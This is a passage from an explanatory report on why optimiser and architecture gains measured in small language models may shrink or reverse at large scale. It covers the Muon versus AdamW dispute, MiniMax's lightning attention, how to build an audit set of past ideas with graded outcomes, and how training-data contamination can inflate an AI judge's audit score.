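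Part of the apparent gain in earlier work came from poorly tuned baselines rather than from scale. Wen, Hall and colleagues took a widely copied recipe for a 100-million-parameter model and made AdamW about twice as fast by changing only its learning rate. Many optimisers claimed to be twice as fast had been compared with similarly undertuned baselines, so those claims were wrong even for the small model.

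A change in batch size can also reorder methods in a way that looks like an effect of model size. Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025), in *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, trained about 2,900 models with up to 720 million parameters. MARS, a relative of AdamW that reduces noise in the gradients, did badly at 124 million parameters with batches of 16,000 tokens, but was one of the two best optimisers at 720 million parameters with batches of a million tokens. MARS also rose to second place at 124 million parameters when the team raised the batch to 262,000 tokens, so the first two results don't show that it needs a large model.

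Muon did better in the first benchmark than in the second. Wen, Hall and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to their larger batches and more extensive tuning. *OmniOpt* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports that optimisers which save memory by aggressively compressing their internal state do well on short texts but deteriorate sharply on longer, more complex inputs. A judge needs to know conditions such as batch size, tuning and input length as well as the parameter count, or it will attribute their effects to model size.

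### The dispute over Muon

Large developers have adopted Muon despite the reported decline. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the large Chinese models Kimi K2, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 among those trained with it, and reports that Kimi K2's training on 15.5 trillion tokens had no sudden jumps in loss. NVIDIA also names Kimi K2 and GLM-5 as models trained with Muon. These examples show that Muon works at very large scale and that its users expected it to be worthwhile. They do not establish how much it improves on AdamW at that scale, which would require training a second model of the same size with AdamW.

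The nearest thing to such a comparison is *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (Khona, Vavre and colleagues, 2026), from a team at NVIDIA. The team trained a mixture-of-experts model on 3 trillion tokens. The model has 30 billion parameters but sends each token through only some of its parts, so about 3 billion are active at a time. The usual batch held 25 million tokens. The scores are averages for each group of tests, except for MMLU, which is a single test of general knowledge.

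| Test | AdamW, usual batch | Muon, usual batch | Muon, double batch | Muon, triple batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 73.38 | 73.71 | 74.80 | 74.00 |
| Coding | 62.22 | 62.23 | 63.70 | 61.89 |
| Mathematics | 79.65 | 82.52 | 81.57 | 81.47 |
| Commonsense reasoning | 81.89 | 82.38 | 82.28 | 82.61 |

At the usual batch size, Muon also had the lower training loss. This is evidence against the forecast that it would fall behind AdamW in larger models, although the forecast concerned a different architecture and much less data per active parameter. The benchmark gains are uneven, and some may be due to chance because each column reports only one run. The team then trained a 72-billion-parameter model with each optimiser, but gave Muon twice AdamW's batch size, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the optimiser from that of batch size. Muon again reached a lower loss, and scored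 higher on coding (63.48 against 58.97) but lower on mathematics (80.79 against 84.04).

Khona and colleagues put more weight on batch size. They found that AdamW performs worse as batches grow, while Muon still trains efficiently with batches of up to 100 million tokens. Muon may therefore have a benefit that appears only in runs large enough to need such batches, even if its advantage at a fixed batch size shrinks. An experiment on one chip would not show that benefit.

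Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, argue that the decline comes from how researchers choose settings for larger models. They tuned each optimiser on a model with 190 million parameters and carried the settings over to models with up to 1.4 billion. They adjusted the learning rates using µP, a set of rules intended to make each training step change every layer's outputs by a similar amount, however wide the layer is. They also reduced the weight decay in proportion to the width.

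With both rules, the matrix-based optimisers Muon, SOAP and Shampoo stayed about 1.4 times as efficient as AdamW at every size. When the team kept the settings the same at every size, the advantage quickly vanished. When they scaled Muon's learning rate and weight decay by a rule that suits AdamW, Muon was less than 1.1 times as efficient as AdamW at 1.4 billion parameters. Whether an optimiser keeps its advantage as models grow can therefore depend on how its settings are scaled.

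This does not prove that poor settings caused the earlier decline, because Wen, Hall and colleagues did adjust theirs for model size. They fitted a curve to the best settings for smaller models and used it to choose settings at 1.2 billion parameters. But they adjusted only the learning rate for Muon, whereas they also adjusted the weight decay for AdamW. They checked the extrapolation with a full search at 1.2 billion parameters, but for AdamW rather than Muon. If Muon's weight decay should have changed with model size, the comparison put Muon at a disadvantage. Qiu and colleagues offer poor transfer of settings only as a hypothesis, because the two sets of experiments also differ in other ways.

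The dispute is about a small difference in loss. By the estimate Qiu and colleagues use, a 2% change in loss corresponds to about a 40% change in compute. The gap between a multiplier of 1.4 and one of 1.1 is therefore only about 1.2% of the loss, which a slightly wrong learning rate could account for.

Three of the researchers who first reported the decline later looked for a way to avoid it. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*, Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026) again found that Muon with ordinary weight decay was only about 10% faster than AdamW at 1.2 billion parameters. They then tried Hyperball, which keeps the overall size of each weight matrix and of each update to it constant. With Hyperball, Muon was 20% to 30% faster than AdamW, and its lead grew with longer training. At 8 billion parameters it finished with a loss 0.04 below AdamW's, but the team chose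 the settings for both runs by hand.

On a public speed benchmark for small models, however, Hyperball made almost no difference to Muon, which reached nearly the same loss in 3,325 steps with or without it. A judge that learned only from that benchmark would have little evidence for combining the two. The benefit may appear only at scale, but these results don't prove it, because the benchmark and the larger runs differ in more than size.

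*Hyperball May Not Be a Free Lunch* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) examines the cause of the improvement. Under ordinary weight decay, Muon's weights grew during training, so each update changed their direction less. Hyperball prevents this. The researchers adjusted the learning rate at each step so that ordinary Muon turned its weights as quickly as the Hyperball version did, which reproduced part of Hyperball's behaviour. They conclude that the two differ mainly in effective step size rather than in Hyperball having a better update direction. If so, Muon's advantage faded at least partly because of how far it moved the weights. Ren, Liu and colleagues (2026) had already proposed rules for carrying learning rates from small models to large ones when the size of the weights is fixed.

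Theory has not resolved the conflict. *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws* (Ramani and Jain, 2026) reports a simulation of simple models in which only the last layer learns. With data meant to resemble natural language, loss fell as a power of model size, with an exponent of 0.31 for a stand-in for Muon and 0.16 for a stand-in for AdamW, so Muon's advantage should grow with size in that setting. But the simulation leaves out most of what a language model does, and Ramani and Jain regard the conflict with the measured decline as an open question.

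#### When lower loss is not the goal

These multipliers all measure progress in pretraining. In *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, Li, Gai and colleagues (2026) studied fine-tuning, in which developers train a finished model further on a specific task. They did nearly 600 pretraining runs on models with 30 million to 600 million parameters, followed by 29,000 fine-tuning runs. For each optimiser, they plotted how well the model learned the new task against how much of its earlier knowledge it lost.

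Muon had the lower pretraining loss at every amount of data. With little data, it also gave the better trade-off after fine-tuning, but AdamW did better with more data. On a set of mathematics questions, AdamW overtook Muon at 320 tokens per parameter for the 30-million-parameter model and at only 10 for the 600-million-parameter model. These points are much closer in total tokens, at roughly 10 billion and 6 billion. The order also reversed when the team chose the pretraining settings for the best results after fine-tuning instead of the lowest pretraining loss, so tuning for pretraining loss does not explain the reversal.

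Their explanation concerns how much disturbance a model can tolerate before a wrong answer overtakes the right one. To gauge this, they measured how far the correct next token's score lies above the average wrong score, then divided by the spread of the wrong scores. A higher ratio means greater tolerance. Models trained with Muon had a higher ratio than those trained with AdamW when there was little data, but a lower one when there was a lot. They also proved that, for a simple memory that links pairs of vectors, plain gradient descent improves relative to Muon in this respect after a single step as the number of facts grows.

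A judge trained on pretraining losses would learn that Muon is better at every size in this study, while one trained on results after fine-tuning would learn that whether Muon is better depends on the amount of data. Both sets of labels are correct, but only the second is relevant to a developer who intends to fine-tune the model. Models of 600 million parameters are still far smaller than frontier models, and the experiment does not cover modern reinforcement learning.

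Optimisers can also be compared by training time. *When Does Muon Actually Win* (2026) compares Muon with AdamW on two small language models and two image models. Muon did better in every comparison with equal data, but AdamW did better on language with equal training time, because Muon's calculations took up over half of that time. Wen, Hall and colleagues cite work in which a good implementation reduces this overhead to under 10%, so a gain measured in hours on a small model may understate what a large laboratory would get. However, using a larger model does not guarantee that Muon will save time. In *Scaling Muon for Diffusion Transformers* (2026), a study of image generators with 1.3 to 15 billion parameters, Muon reached a lower loss after the same number of steps at all four sizes, but AdamW reached intermediate loss levels in less time.

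It is not yet known whether Muon still needs fewer tokens well beyond 1.4 billion parameters when both optimisers are tuned as well as possible. Careful searches for the best settings stop near that size, and the larger comparisons use settings that researchers transferred by rule or chose by hand. A judge given a label such as "Muon helps less in large models" would learn something that may be true only for one way of choosing weight decay. A usable label would have to specify the tuning rule, batch size, amount of data and measure of success.

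### Obstacles that appear only in larger models

Some ideas lose their benefit because another part of the recipe stops working as the model grows. One example is small initialisation, which starts training with weights closer to zero than usual. In one set of experiments, it lowered the loss by 0.05 in a model with 0.1 billion parameters but by only 0.003 in one with 1.5 billion. By the definitions above, 0.047 of the gain was small-scale-only benefit. But after the researchers removed two architectural obstacles, small initialisation helped the larger model too.

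The label therefore depends on whether the large recipe includes the repair. A judge that expected the full 0.05 at 1.5 billion parameters would be far too optimistic if the repair were left out. If the repair were included, a judge that had learned "small initialisation fades with scale" would be too pessimistic, because it would be applying a true result about one architecture to another, much as the nearest-neighbour predictor did with Nanochat and Muon.

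The performance of the optimizer SOAP changed more sharply with model size. To save time, the standard version updates part of its internal description of the gradients only about every ten steps, and each update leaves out the newest gradient. Khona and colleagues found that with large batches this description became outdated early in training. The loss oscillated and then settled in a model with 621 million parameters, but training diverged in a model with 8 billion, and the result was much worse than with AdamW.

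When the team updated the description at every step and included the newest gradient, the jumps in loss disappeared and SOAP performed about as well as Muon. The label "SOAP diverges at 8 billion parameters" therefore applies to one implementation rather than to SOAP itself. The small run's oscillating loss was a warning, but a record that kept only the final score would have omitted it, so a judge trained on such records could not learn to recognise it.

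### Badly run small experiments

In other cases, the small experiment itself is flawed. *Small-Scale Experiments: Are We There Yet?* (2026) examines how much tuning small models need before their results predict anything. The results did not follow a scaling law with 4 combinations of settings at each model size, but they followed an accurate one with 256.

If 5% of all configurations are close to the best, a random set of 4 has about a 19% chance (1 − 0.95⁴) of including at least one of them, and a random set of 256 is practically certain to include one. A laboratory that tries only a few configurations will therefore find a good one at some model sizes and not at others, and the resulting jumps in performance can look as if scale had changed the value of an idea.

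With thorough tuning, the small experiments reproduced the advantage that pre-normalisation was already known to have in practice. Pre-normalisation rescales the signal before each layer's calculations instead of after them. The result suggests that some ideas that seem to need a large model only need a better small experiment. But the researchers knew the right answer beforehand, and one result cannot show how often the method would identify an idea whose large-scale value is unknown.

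Giving every idea the same settings can make a comparison unfair, as happens when laboratories use small models to choose training data. Different collections of text work best with different learning rates, so a single rate can give one collection an advantage that disappears once developers tune the large model. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) proposes using a much lower learning rate than usual in the small runs, which raised the rank correlation between small and large models from under 0.75 to above 0.92.

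A judge trained on the original small runs would have learned, in part, which data suited the learning rate those runs used. Using a lower rate in the small runs gives better labels without more large runs.

A badly run small experiment can also hide a real gain. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to spend most additional compute on larger models rather than more data. The Chinchilla study of 2022 found that model size and data should grow at the same rate. According to Gundlach and colleagues, later work traced the difference to the 2020 study's small models, incomplete parameter count and fixed warm-up period, during which the learning rate rises to its full value.

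Gundlach and colleagues calculated how much compute the Chinchilla rule saves over the earlier rule from Kaplan and colleagues, assuming the Chinchilla rule is correct. The two rules are about equally efficient in the range that Kaplan and colleagues tested, but the Chinchilla rule is more efficient in larger runs, and at 2023 budgets it would have reduced the compute needed by a factor of 3.7. A small experiment comparing the two rules would therefore have shown almost no gain, even with better-tuned runs, because the benefit appears at sizes the experiment did not include.

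### How often the order reverses

These cases cannot show how common reversals are, because researchers are more likely to publish a ranking that changed surprisingly than one that stayed the same. Estimating how often reversals happen requires a set of ideas that were all tested at both small and large sizes, regardless of their results at the small size. Magnusson and colleagues (2025) provide such a set in *DataDecide*, for which they trained models on 25 collections of text at a series of sizes up to 1 billion parameters. The ranking at 150 million parameters correctly predicted the better collection at 1 billion in about 80% of comparisons, so it would be wrong for about 60 of the 300 possible pairs.

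A judge that perfectly reproduced the small-scale order would therefore be right on about 80% of pairs at 1 billion parameters. It would appear to be good at predicting large-scale results, even though its predictions took no account of scale. Only the other 20% of pairs, where the order reverses, would test whether a judge can account for gains that shrink as models grow.

Not all of that fifth reflects a real effect of scale. Two collections of nearly equal quality may swap places by chance. If a tenth of all pairs were effectively tied, chance would reverse about half of those, or 5% of the total. Poor settings can cause more reversals, and the study of lower learning rates allows a rough estimate of how many. If results follow a normal distribution, about 22% of pairs reverse between the small and large models at a rank correlation of 0.75, and about 12% at 0.92. The learning rate in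 the small runs, rather than model size, would therefore account for close to half of the reversals in that study.

The one-in-five figure applies to choices of data and a roughly sevenfold increase in model size. Reversals could be much more frequent over the millionfold increase in compute between the records typically used to train judges and a frontier run, especially among ideas with unequal scaling exponents. They could also be rarer among ideas that differ greatly in value. No comparable estimate covers a broad mix of optimisers, architectures and data, so a laboratory cannot yet tell what share of its own small-scale labels would be wrong at frontier scale.

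## Building a test set from past ideas

In a fair test, the judge predicts which ideas will help less as models grow, using only what researchers knew before the large run. Later results would make the answer easy. The test needs an audit set, a collection of ideas with known large-scale outcomes that the judge's developers kept out of its training.

### Turning an old idea into a question

The auditor first picks a decision date, a day when a laboratory could have chosen whether to try the idea in a large model. Everything the judge sees must come from before that day, and the outcome must come from after it. *Proof of Time* (2026), a benchmark for judgments about scientific papers, takes its evidence from one snapshot of its sources and the right answers from a later snapshot of the same sources. The earlier snapshot dates from January 2025 for most models, but from 1 September 2025 for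 GPT-5.2, because that model's knowledge runs to the end of August.

A paper's text may be newer than its submission date. *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026) sorts papers by first submission so that a later revision cannot move a paper into the wrong period, but notes that the text needs a separate check. For example, if a paper submitted in March gained a larger experiment in a November revision, a judge with a June decision date should see only the March version.

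The auditor then describes the idea as its inventors could have described it on that date. In existing test sets, a language model usually writes the description from the finished paper. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* had the model leave out results, comparisons, the year and the names of authors and models. This hides the result, but the description can still reflect hindsight. If an optimiser turned out to fail with large batches, the finished paper will probably discuss batch size at length, and so may a summary of it. A proposal or code change written before the run is a safer source.

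Each entry also needs the small-scale evidence and the later large-scale result. Both should include the size of the gain, the measure, the number of parameters and tokens, the batch size, the tuning of the baseline, the number of repeated runs and the source. Some test sets include much less. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, the label records only which of two ideas won on more benchmarks, so an idea that won four out of five would get the same label whether its lead was large or tiny. An auditor can't tell from such labels whether a gain shrank at larger scale.

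Someone then grades how firm the large-scale result is, preferably before seeing the judge's score, because a grader who has seen the score may be tempted to find fault with a label the judge got wrong.

The auditor asks the judge for a score only after this. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) includes a prompt that would need little change. It gives the judge the training budget, the measure, the fixed settings, the reference recipe and the proposed change, and asks for the median gain from a single run. It also tells the judge not to infer anything from the order of the ideas, from omissions or from the possibility that someone has already run the experiment. A judge may still be unable to ignore a famous outcome it remembers, which is a separate problem. To audit scale bias, the auditor must ask about the large-scale recipe and supply the small-scale results as evidence.

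### A complete record: lightning attention

The Chinese developer MiniMax has published accounts of both how one idea began and how it turned out. In the usual softmax attention, a Transformer compares each token with every earlier one, so the compute required grows with the square of the text's length. Linear attention instead keeps a running summary of fixed size, so its compute grows only in proportion to length. Lightning attention is a fast implementation of linear attention. On its own it was poor at finding facts in long texts, so MiniMax tried a hybrid, with lightning attention in seven of every eight layers and softmax attention in the eighth.

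*MiniMax-01* (2025) describes the small experiments and the 456-billion-parameter model that MiniMax then built on the hybrid design. The company's later M2 model went back to full softmax attention. Sun, the head of M2's pretraining, explained the reversal in *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?*, and the company gave the same account in a technical report, *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026).

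| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision date | January 2025, when MiniMax published the small results (leave out those of the 456-billion-parameter model) |
| Baseline | Softmax attention in every layer |
| Idea | Lightning attention in seven of every eight layers |
| Small-scale evidence | Models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters, up to 300 billion tokens: lower loss for the same compute. Mixture-of-experts model with 28 billion parameters (5 billion active), 1 trillion tokens: better on six of eight tests |
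| Question for the judge | Will the hybrid match full attention in a model with 456 billion parameters (45.9 billion active), including on complex reasoning? |
| Large-scale result | Clear deficits in multi-hop reasoning, which combines several separate facts. Exact model size and scores not given |
| Source | Sun's post, October 2025; MiniMax's report, May 2026 |
| Grade | Negative; developer's account without a published side-by-side comparison |
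| Other reasons for dropping it | Immature software, sensitivity to low numerical precision, difficulty reusing stored computations |

A careful judge could have used a clue in the small-scale results. MiniMax fitted the loss at compute C as 3.7087·C^(−0.0798) for softmax attention and 3.4797·C^(−0.0763) for the hybrid. The hybrid's loss starts lower but falls more slowly, so its compute multiplier shrinks by about a quarter with every thousandfold increase in compute. The clue is weak because MiniMax used one learning rate for all the models and did not subtract a floor from the losses, and either choice could produce a difference in exponents this small.

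It is also unclear whether scale caused the failure. According to Sun, the small hybrids looked as good as full attention on the standard tests of the time, such as MMLU and MATH, and the weakness showed up in complex reasoning at a larger scale. The small models may have had the same weakness, but nobody tested them for it. The record is therefore stronger evidence that the idea disappointed in a large model than that its benefit shrank with size. An audit of scale bias needs evidence that the benefit shrank, and getting it would require running the reasoning tests at both sizes.

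The M2 report does include a large-scale comparison, but it tests a different idea, sliding-window attention, in which each token can attend only to the most recent stretch of text. At M2's size, 229.9 billion parameters, a hybrid with these windows scored 85.6 on MMLU against 85.5 for full attention, but 72 against 90 on one task that requires retrieving words from a very long text. After further training, the hybrid scored higher on one customer-service test (67.5 against 62.3) and much lower on another (21.0 against 32.5). MiniMax made these hybrids by converting a model partway through pretraining, and Sun says that some attention patterns form early and barely change afterwards. These results therefore can't serve as the missing comparison for lightning attention, or even for sliding windows in a model trained with them from the start.

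Other laboratories reached the opposite conclusion about related designs. *Every Attention Matters* (2025) reports scaling curves in which a linear hybrid consistently beat softmax attention, and its larger model uses the same seven-to-one ratio as MiniMax's. In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter hybrid that matched Olmo 3's MMLU score with 49% fewer tokens. But they used a different kind of linear layer, and it replaced sliding-window layers in Olmo 3, so their experiment did not test replacing full attention, which is what MiniMax tested.

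A label such as "efficient attention fails at scale" would therefore be wrong, although many people drew that conclusion from Sun's post. *Trouble in LA LA Land* (2025), a blog post by a researcher whose team was building hybrids, objected within days that MiniMax had not claimed this. By 2026 the company was preparing its M3 model with a new sparse attention mechanism, according to VentureBeat's *MiniMax teases upcoming M3 model with new sparse attention mechanism*. A record should include the exact change, the exact baseline and the date of the label.

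### How firm is an outcome?

Most ideas leave much less evidence than this one. An auditor could grade that evidence on a five-step scale and separately note whether the outcome was good or bad. The strongest example in the table comes from *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which tested Softpick, a variant of softmax attention that sets weak connections to exactly zero.

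| Grade | Evidence at the target scale | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A | Runs with and without the idea, otherwise alike, repeated often enough to measure chance | Softpick, if the target is 1.2 billion parameters: three runs each |
| B | One run with the idea and one without, with small differences between the recipes | Olmo Hybrid at 7 billion parameters |
| C | A developer's account, without a published comparison | MiniMax's lightning attention |
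| D | Adoption or abandonment, without a reported test | An activation function that many laboratories use |
| E | Silence | Most published ideas |

The grade depends on the target scale. The Softpick result would be grade A for a laboratory building 1.2-billion-parameter models, but only more small-scale evidence for one building frontier models.

An idea that nobody mentions again should get no label. It may have failed in a large run that a company kept private, or nobody may have tried it. Counting such ideas as failures would reward a judge for scoring obscure ideas low, whatever their merit.

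Adoption is harder to assess because it does carry some information. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) retested more than 40 published changes to the Transformer and found that most did not meaningfully help. They argued that the changes would have been more widely adopted if they had transferred easily to other code and tasks. One change that did help was SwiGLU, an activation function that multiplies two transformed copies of the signal. It reduced the final loss from 1.838 to 1.789 without slowing training much. *Numerical stability analysis of large language models* (2025) lists seven later model families that use SwiGLU, including Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek-V3.

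An idea with seven adopters may have been tested only once. *The novelty exposed* (2026) recounts that Llama combined choices from earlier papers and then became a common base for other open models. Later developers could therefore inherit SwiGLU without testing it. Suppose 80% of good ideas and 20% of bad ones pass a laboratory's own test. One pass then multiplies the odds that an idea is good by 4. Seven independent passes multiply them by 4⁷, or about 16,000, but if six laboratories copied the first, the factor is only 4.

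Laboratories also adopt ideas for reasons other than a lower loss. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) explains that OLMo 2 uses QK-Norm, which rescales the vectors that attention compares, because very large attention scores can make training diverge. A judge that predicted no change in loss from QK-Norm might be right even though the idea spread.

A good idea can also fail to be adopted. In the experiments of Narang and colleagues, mixture of softmaxes had the highest average score on a set of language-understanding tests, 76.77 against 71.66 for the baseline, but it made training more than a third slower. Product key memory, which looks up stored values in a large table, had a lower loss than the baseline but ran at 0.25 steps per second instead of 3.50, because the team's software handled it inefficiently. Better software or different chips could change whether such an idea is worth using without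 changing what the model learns. The record should therefore keep quality per training step, training speed and adoption in separate fields, and the auditor should ask the judge about one of them at a time.

### Where to draw the line

Grades still have to be converted into right and wrong answers using a threshold, and the choice of threshold can determine which judge looks better. Zhao and colleagues tested 20 configurations, including the baseline, at 1.2 billion parameters. Across three training runs of the baseline, its average score on twelve tests had a standard deviation of 0.0021. Six changes beat the baseline by more than two standard deviations.

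With 19 changes to compare, however, there is about a 62% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁹) that at least one useless change passes a 5% significance test. After a Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of comparisons, only Softpick and HybridNorm still passed. The team then tried 13 configurations at 3 billion parameters. HybridNorm diverged in all three attempts, while the other five of the original six changes, including Softpick, beat the baseline again. Softpick was therefore the only change to pass both the corrected significance test and the test at 3 billion parameters.

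Suppose one judge approved all six of those changes and a more cautious judge approved only Softpick. If success means beating the baseline at 3 billion parameters, the first judge was right about five of its six choices and the cautious one missed four good ideas. If it instead means passing the strict test at 1.2 billion and training stably at 3 billion, the first judge was right about only one of the six and the cautious one made no mistakes. An auditor who chose the definition of success after seeing the scores could make either judge look better.

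Neither threshold is obviously right. The lenient one relies on a single baseline run at 3 billion parameters, so if that run did unusually badly by chance, every change looked better than it was. The strict one treats weak evidence of a benefit as evidence of no benefit. Reporting the result under both thresholds, along with a third count that leaves out unclear cases, would show whether a conclusion depends on the choice of threshold.

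An idea's label also depends on the measure used. In the same study, replacing softmax with a sigmoid function raised the loss by only 2.4% but cut the average test score by 16 percentage points. An auditor who had only the losses might have labeled the change nearly harmless.

### The winners that nobody tried

Even with careful grading, a test set has no outcomes for runs that never took place. Suppose researchers propose 200 ideas and test them all in small models. Sixty look good, and laboratories try all of those in large models. Of the 140 that look poor, 14 would have worked in large models, but researchers try only 2 of those 14 at that scale.

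| Small-scale result | Ideas | Would work at large scale | Known to work because someone tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 60 | 24 | 24 |
| Poor | 140 | 14 | 2 |
| Total | 200 | 38 | 26 |

A judge that follows only the small-scale results approves the 60 ideas that worked at small scale and rejects the 140 that didn't. It misses 14 of the 38 true winners, or 37%. The historical record contains only 26 winners, and the judge misses 2 of them, or 8%.

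The record would also understate the gain from a better judge. If a judge recognised all 14 hidden winners and still approved the 24 obvious ones, it would find 38 winners instead of 24. But the historical record would show an improvement only from 24 to 26, which an auditor could easily attribute to luck.

The opposite error, approving an idea that fails in large models, is much easier to see. Of the 60 ideas that looked good in small models, 36 failed in large ones. A judge that follows small-scale results is therefore wrong about 60% of the ideas it approves, and in this example all of those errors are on record because laboratories ran the large-scale tests. As long as laboratories report their failures, past ideas can show whether a judge overrates gains that fade at larger scale, but they show very little about whether it overlooks ideas that help only large models.

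Researchers usually can't estimate how many poor-looking ideas would have worked just by scaling up the results from those they tried. If a laboratory had chosen 20 of the 140 poor-looking ideas at random and found 2 winners, it could multiply by seven and estimate that there were 14. But researchers usually try a poor-looking idea because they have some special reason to believe in it, so the right multiplier is unknown.

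Systematic retests also leave out ideas that someone tried once in a small model and abandoned. Narang and colleagues chose from published changes, nearly all of which had presumably looked good to their inventors in some experiment. Zhao and colleagues required each change to have at least one published evaluation in a model of 0.5 billion parameters or more. Both studies are still useful because they report failures along with successes.

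### Where to find past results

Besides these retests, an auditor can use collections of losses from published models and the logs of open projects. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (Choshen, Zhang and Andreas, 2024) contains the largest such collection of losses. Open projects include Marin, a laboratory that records its experiments publicly as it runs them, and OLMo, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI.

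| Source | What it holds | Scales |
|---|---|---|
| Narang and colleagues | Over 40 published changes under one recipe | Mostly about 223 million parameters; 34 billion tokens |
| Zhao and colleagues | 20 configurations, 13 of them also tried at a larger size | 1.2 and 3 billion parameters; about 23 billion tokens |
| Choshen and colleagues | Losses, and some test scores, for 485 models in more than 40 families | Mostly families whose largest model exceeds 3 billion parameters; up to 175 billion |
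| Marin | Settings, code versions, data, metrics and short conclusions | Small runs of 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters; full models of 8 and 32 billion |
| Merrill and colleagues | A hybrid and a Transformer at several sizes, with public logs for the largest pair | 60 million to 1 billion parameters, then 7 billion with about 6 trillion tokens |

Narang and colleagues deliberately kept the settings fixed, so a failure in their table means that a change did not help with settings suited to something close to the baseline. To see how much this mattered, they tried 25 more configurations of one design, the Universal Transformer, which applies the same block of layers repeatedly. Only 2 improved on the first attempt, and the best reduced the loss from 2.40 to 2.265, still worse than the baseline's 2.182. The team also asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check its code, and the six who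 replied found no mistakes. The failures are therefore probably real at that size, though tuning one design does not show that the others would still fail if tuned.

By itself, this study supplies only small-scale evidence for a modern audit. Zhao and colleagues come closer to a set of paired results because they tested some changes at two sizes. For the seven promising changes that finished training at 3 billion parameters, the rank correlation between the two sizes was −0.27. The team warns against reading much into this apparent abundance of discordant pairs, since most of the changes had one run at each size and a correlation that far from zero arises easily by chance with seven items. The larger models also saw the same number of tokens as the smaller ones, so tokens per parameter fell from about 19 to 8. Any real change in order could come from that drop instead of from size.

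The collection from Choshen and colleagues includes much larger models but rarely isolates an idea, because model families differ in data, tuning and code as well as architecture. König and colleagues also warn that newer families tend to have both newer architectures and training data closer to the benchmarks, so a comparison can attribute an effect of the data to the architecture. Even a bug can have a larger effect than an idea. For example, the collection contains two versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model whose losses differ by 40% because the developers corrected inconsistencies in their code. In an audit set, the collection is probably most useful for its scaling curves for baselines and the few cases in which developers deliberately changed one thing.

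Marin's logs have an advantage that finished papers lack. The project captures all its experiments as issues on the code-sharing site GitHub, so an auditor can often find a description that someone wrote before the result existed. Marin also plans to publish its failures as well as its successes, according to Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025). The small end of the range includes runs such as those in Xu, in *Qwen 3 speedruns (QK Norm, Muon)*, at four sizes up to 1.2 billion parameters. (Muon's own outcome is too disputed for a simple label.)

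The logs take work to use. Marin's *Selected Experiment Reports* gives conclusions as short as "Llama3 tokenizer is the best", which an auditor would have to check against the linked runs. The team trained its 8-billion-parameter model in phases that it did not plan in advance, so comparing two phases is not a controlled experiment. Near the end of the 32-billion-parameter run, the team found that questions from GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, had gotten into its training data. An auditor who copied a score from before the correction would credit an idea with the effect of leaked answers.

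A single record can also combine several sources, as it would for that 32-billion-parameter run. Marin reused a recipe that had worked at 8 billion parameters, but the loss became unstable after about 70,000 steps, and Marin fixed this by switching to a design with QK-Norm. In the retest by Zhao and colleagues, QK-Norm had raised the average test score by 0.005 at 1.2 billion parameters and 0.014 at 3 billion. An auditor could show a judge only the 1.2-billion result and ask whether QK-Norm would be worth including in a much larger model. The answer appears to be yes, but the evidence is Marin's account of a single run that changed design partway through, so the label deserves a C.

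The most reliable large-scale comparison in the table is the pair of 7-billion-parameter models from Merrill and colleagues, but it has only one run per model. The models also had slightly different numbers of attention heads and differed in a few other settings. After pretraining, the hybrid scored higher on mathematics (27.0 against 23.3) but lower on code (17.1 against 19.6). Each run took roughly 2.5 × 10²³ operations, about 1/400 of a frontier run of 10²⁶, so a laboratory that wants reliable labels at the frontier will have to look in its own records or pay for new runs.

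## When the judge already knows the outcome

If a judge is built on a recent language model, its training data may include how past ideas turned out. For example, MiniMax's account of dropping lightning attention has been online since October 2025, so a model trained on web pages from 2026 could recall the outcome instead of predicting it. This contamination can hide scale bias completely.

Suppose an auditor tests a judge on discordant pairs, and the judge has memorized the outcomes of 60% of them. On the other 40% it has to predict the outcome, and its bias toward the small-scale winner makes it right only 30% of the time. It scores 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 72% in the audit, but it would score only 30% on new discordant pairs, where it has no memorized outcomes to use. It would still beat an uncontaminated judge in the audit that scores 60% on both old and new pairs. A judge with the same bias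 would score above 50% in the audit if it had memorized just 29% of the outcomes.

Ordinary benchmarks leak too, but their makers can easily replace a leaked question, for instance by writing a new mathematics problem and solving it. Replacing a leaked idea takes another large training run. Ideas with well-established outcomes are also the most likely to leak, because several groups have tested them in large models and published the results, which end up in training data. If the auditor drops every idea that the judge might have read about, the remaining ones will tend to have the least reliable labels.

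In backtesting, a language model makes forecasts as of a past date about events that have since happened. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) uses a simple mathematical model to show that remembering outcomes reduces the measured error most when the outcomes are surprising. The paper assumes that memory shifts the forecast the language model would have made without it some fraction w of the way towards the true outcome. It measures error as the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. Memory then removes a share w(2 − w) of the error the forecast would otherwise have had, and that error is largest for surprising outcomes.

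In a discordant pair, a judge with no memory of the outcome might give the better idea only a 30% chance, for a squared error of 0.7² = 0.49. In an easy pair, it might give the better idea 90%, for an error of 0.01. Perfect memory would remove both errors, so it improves the score 49 times as much on the discordant pair. With w = 0.5, the forecast on the discordant pair rises from 30% to 65%, and the error falls by three quarters. If the auditor counts only which idea the judge picks, w = 0.5 scores as well as perfect memory, because 65% is enough to pick the right idea. The formula does not cover misleading memories. For example, a judge that remembered only "efficient attention fails at scale" would do worse on Olmo Hybrid than one that remembered nothing.

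### How an outcome reaches the judge

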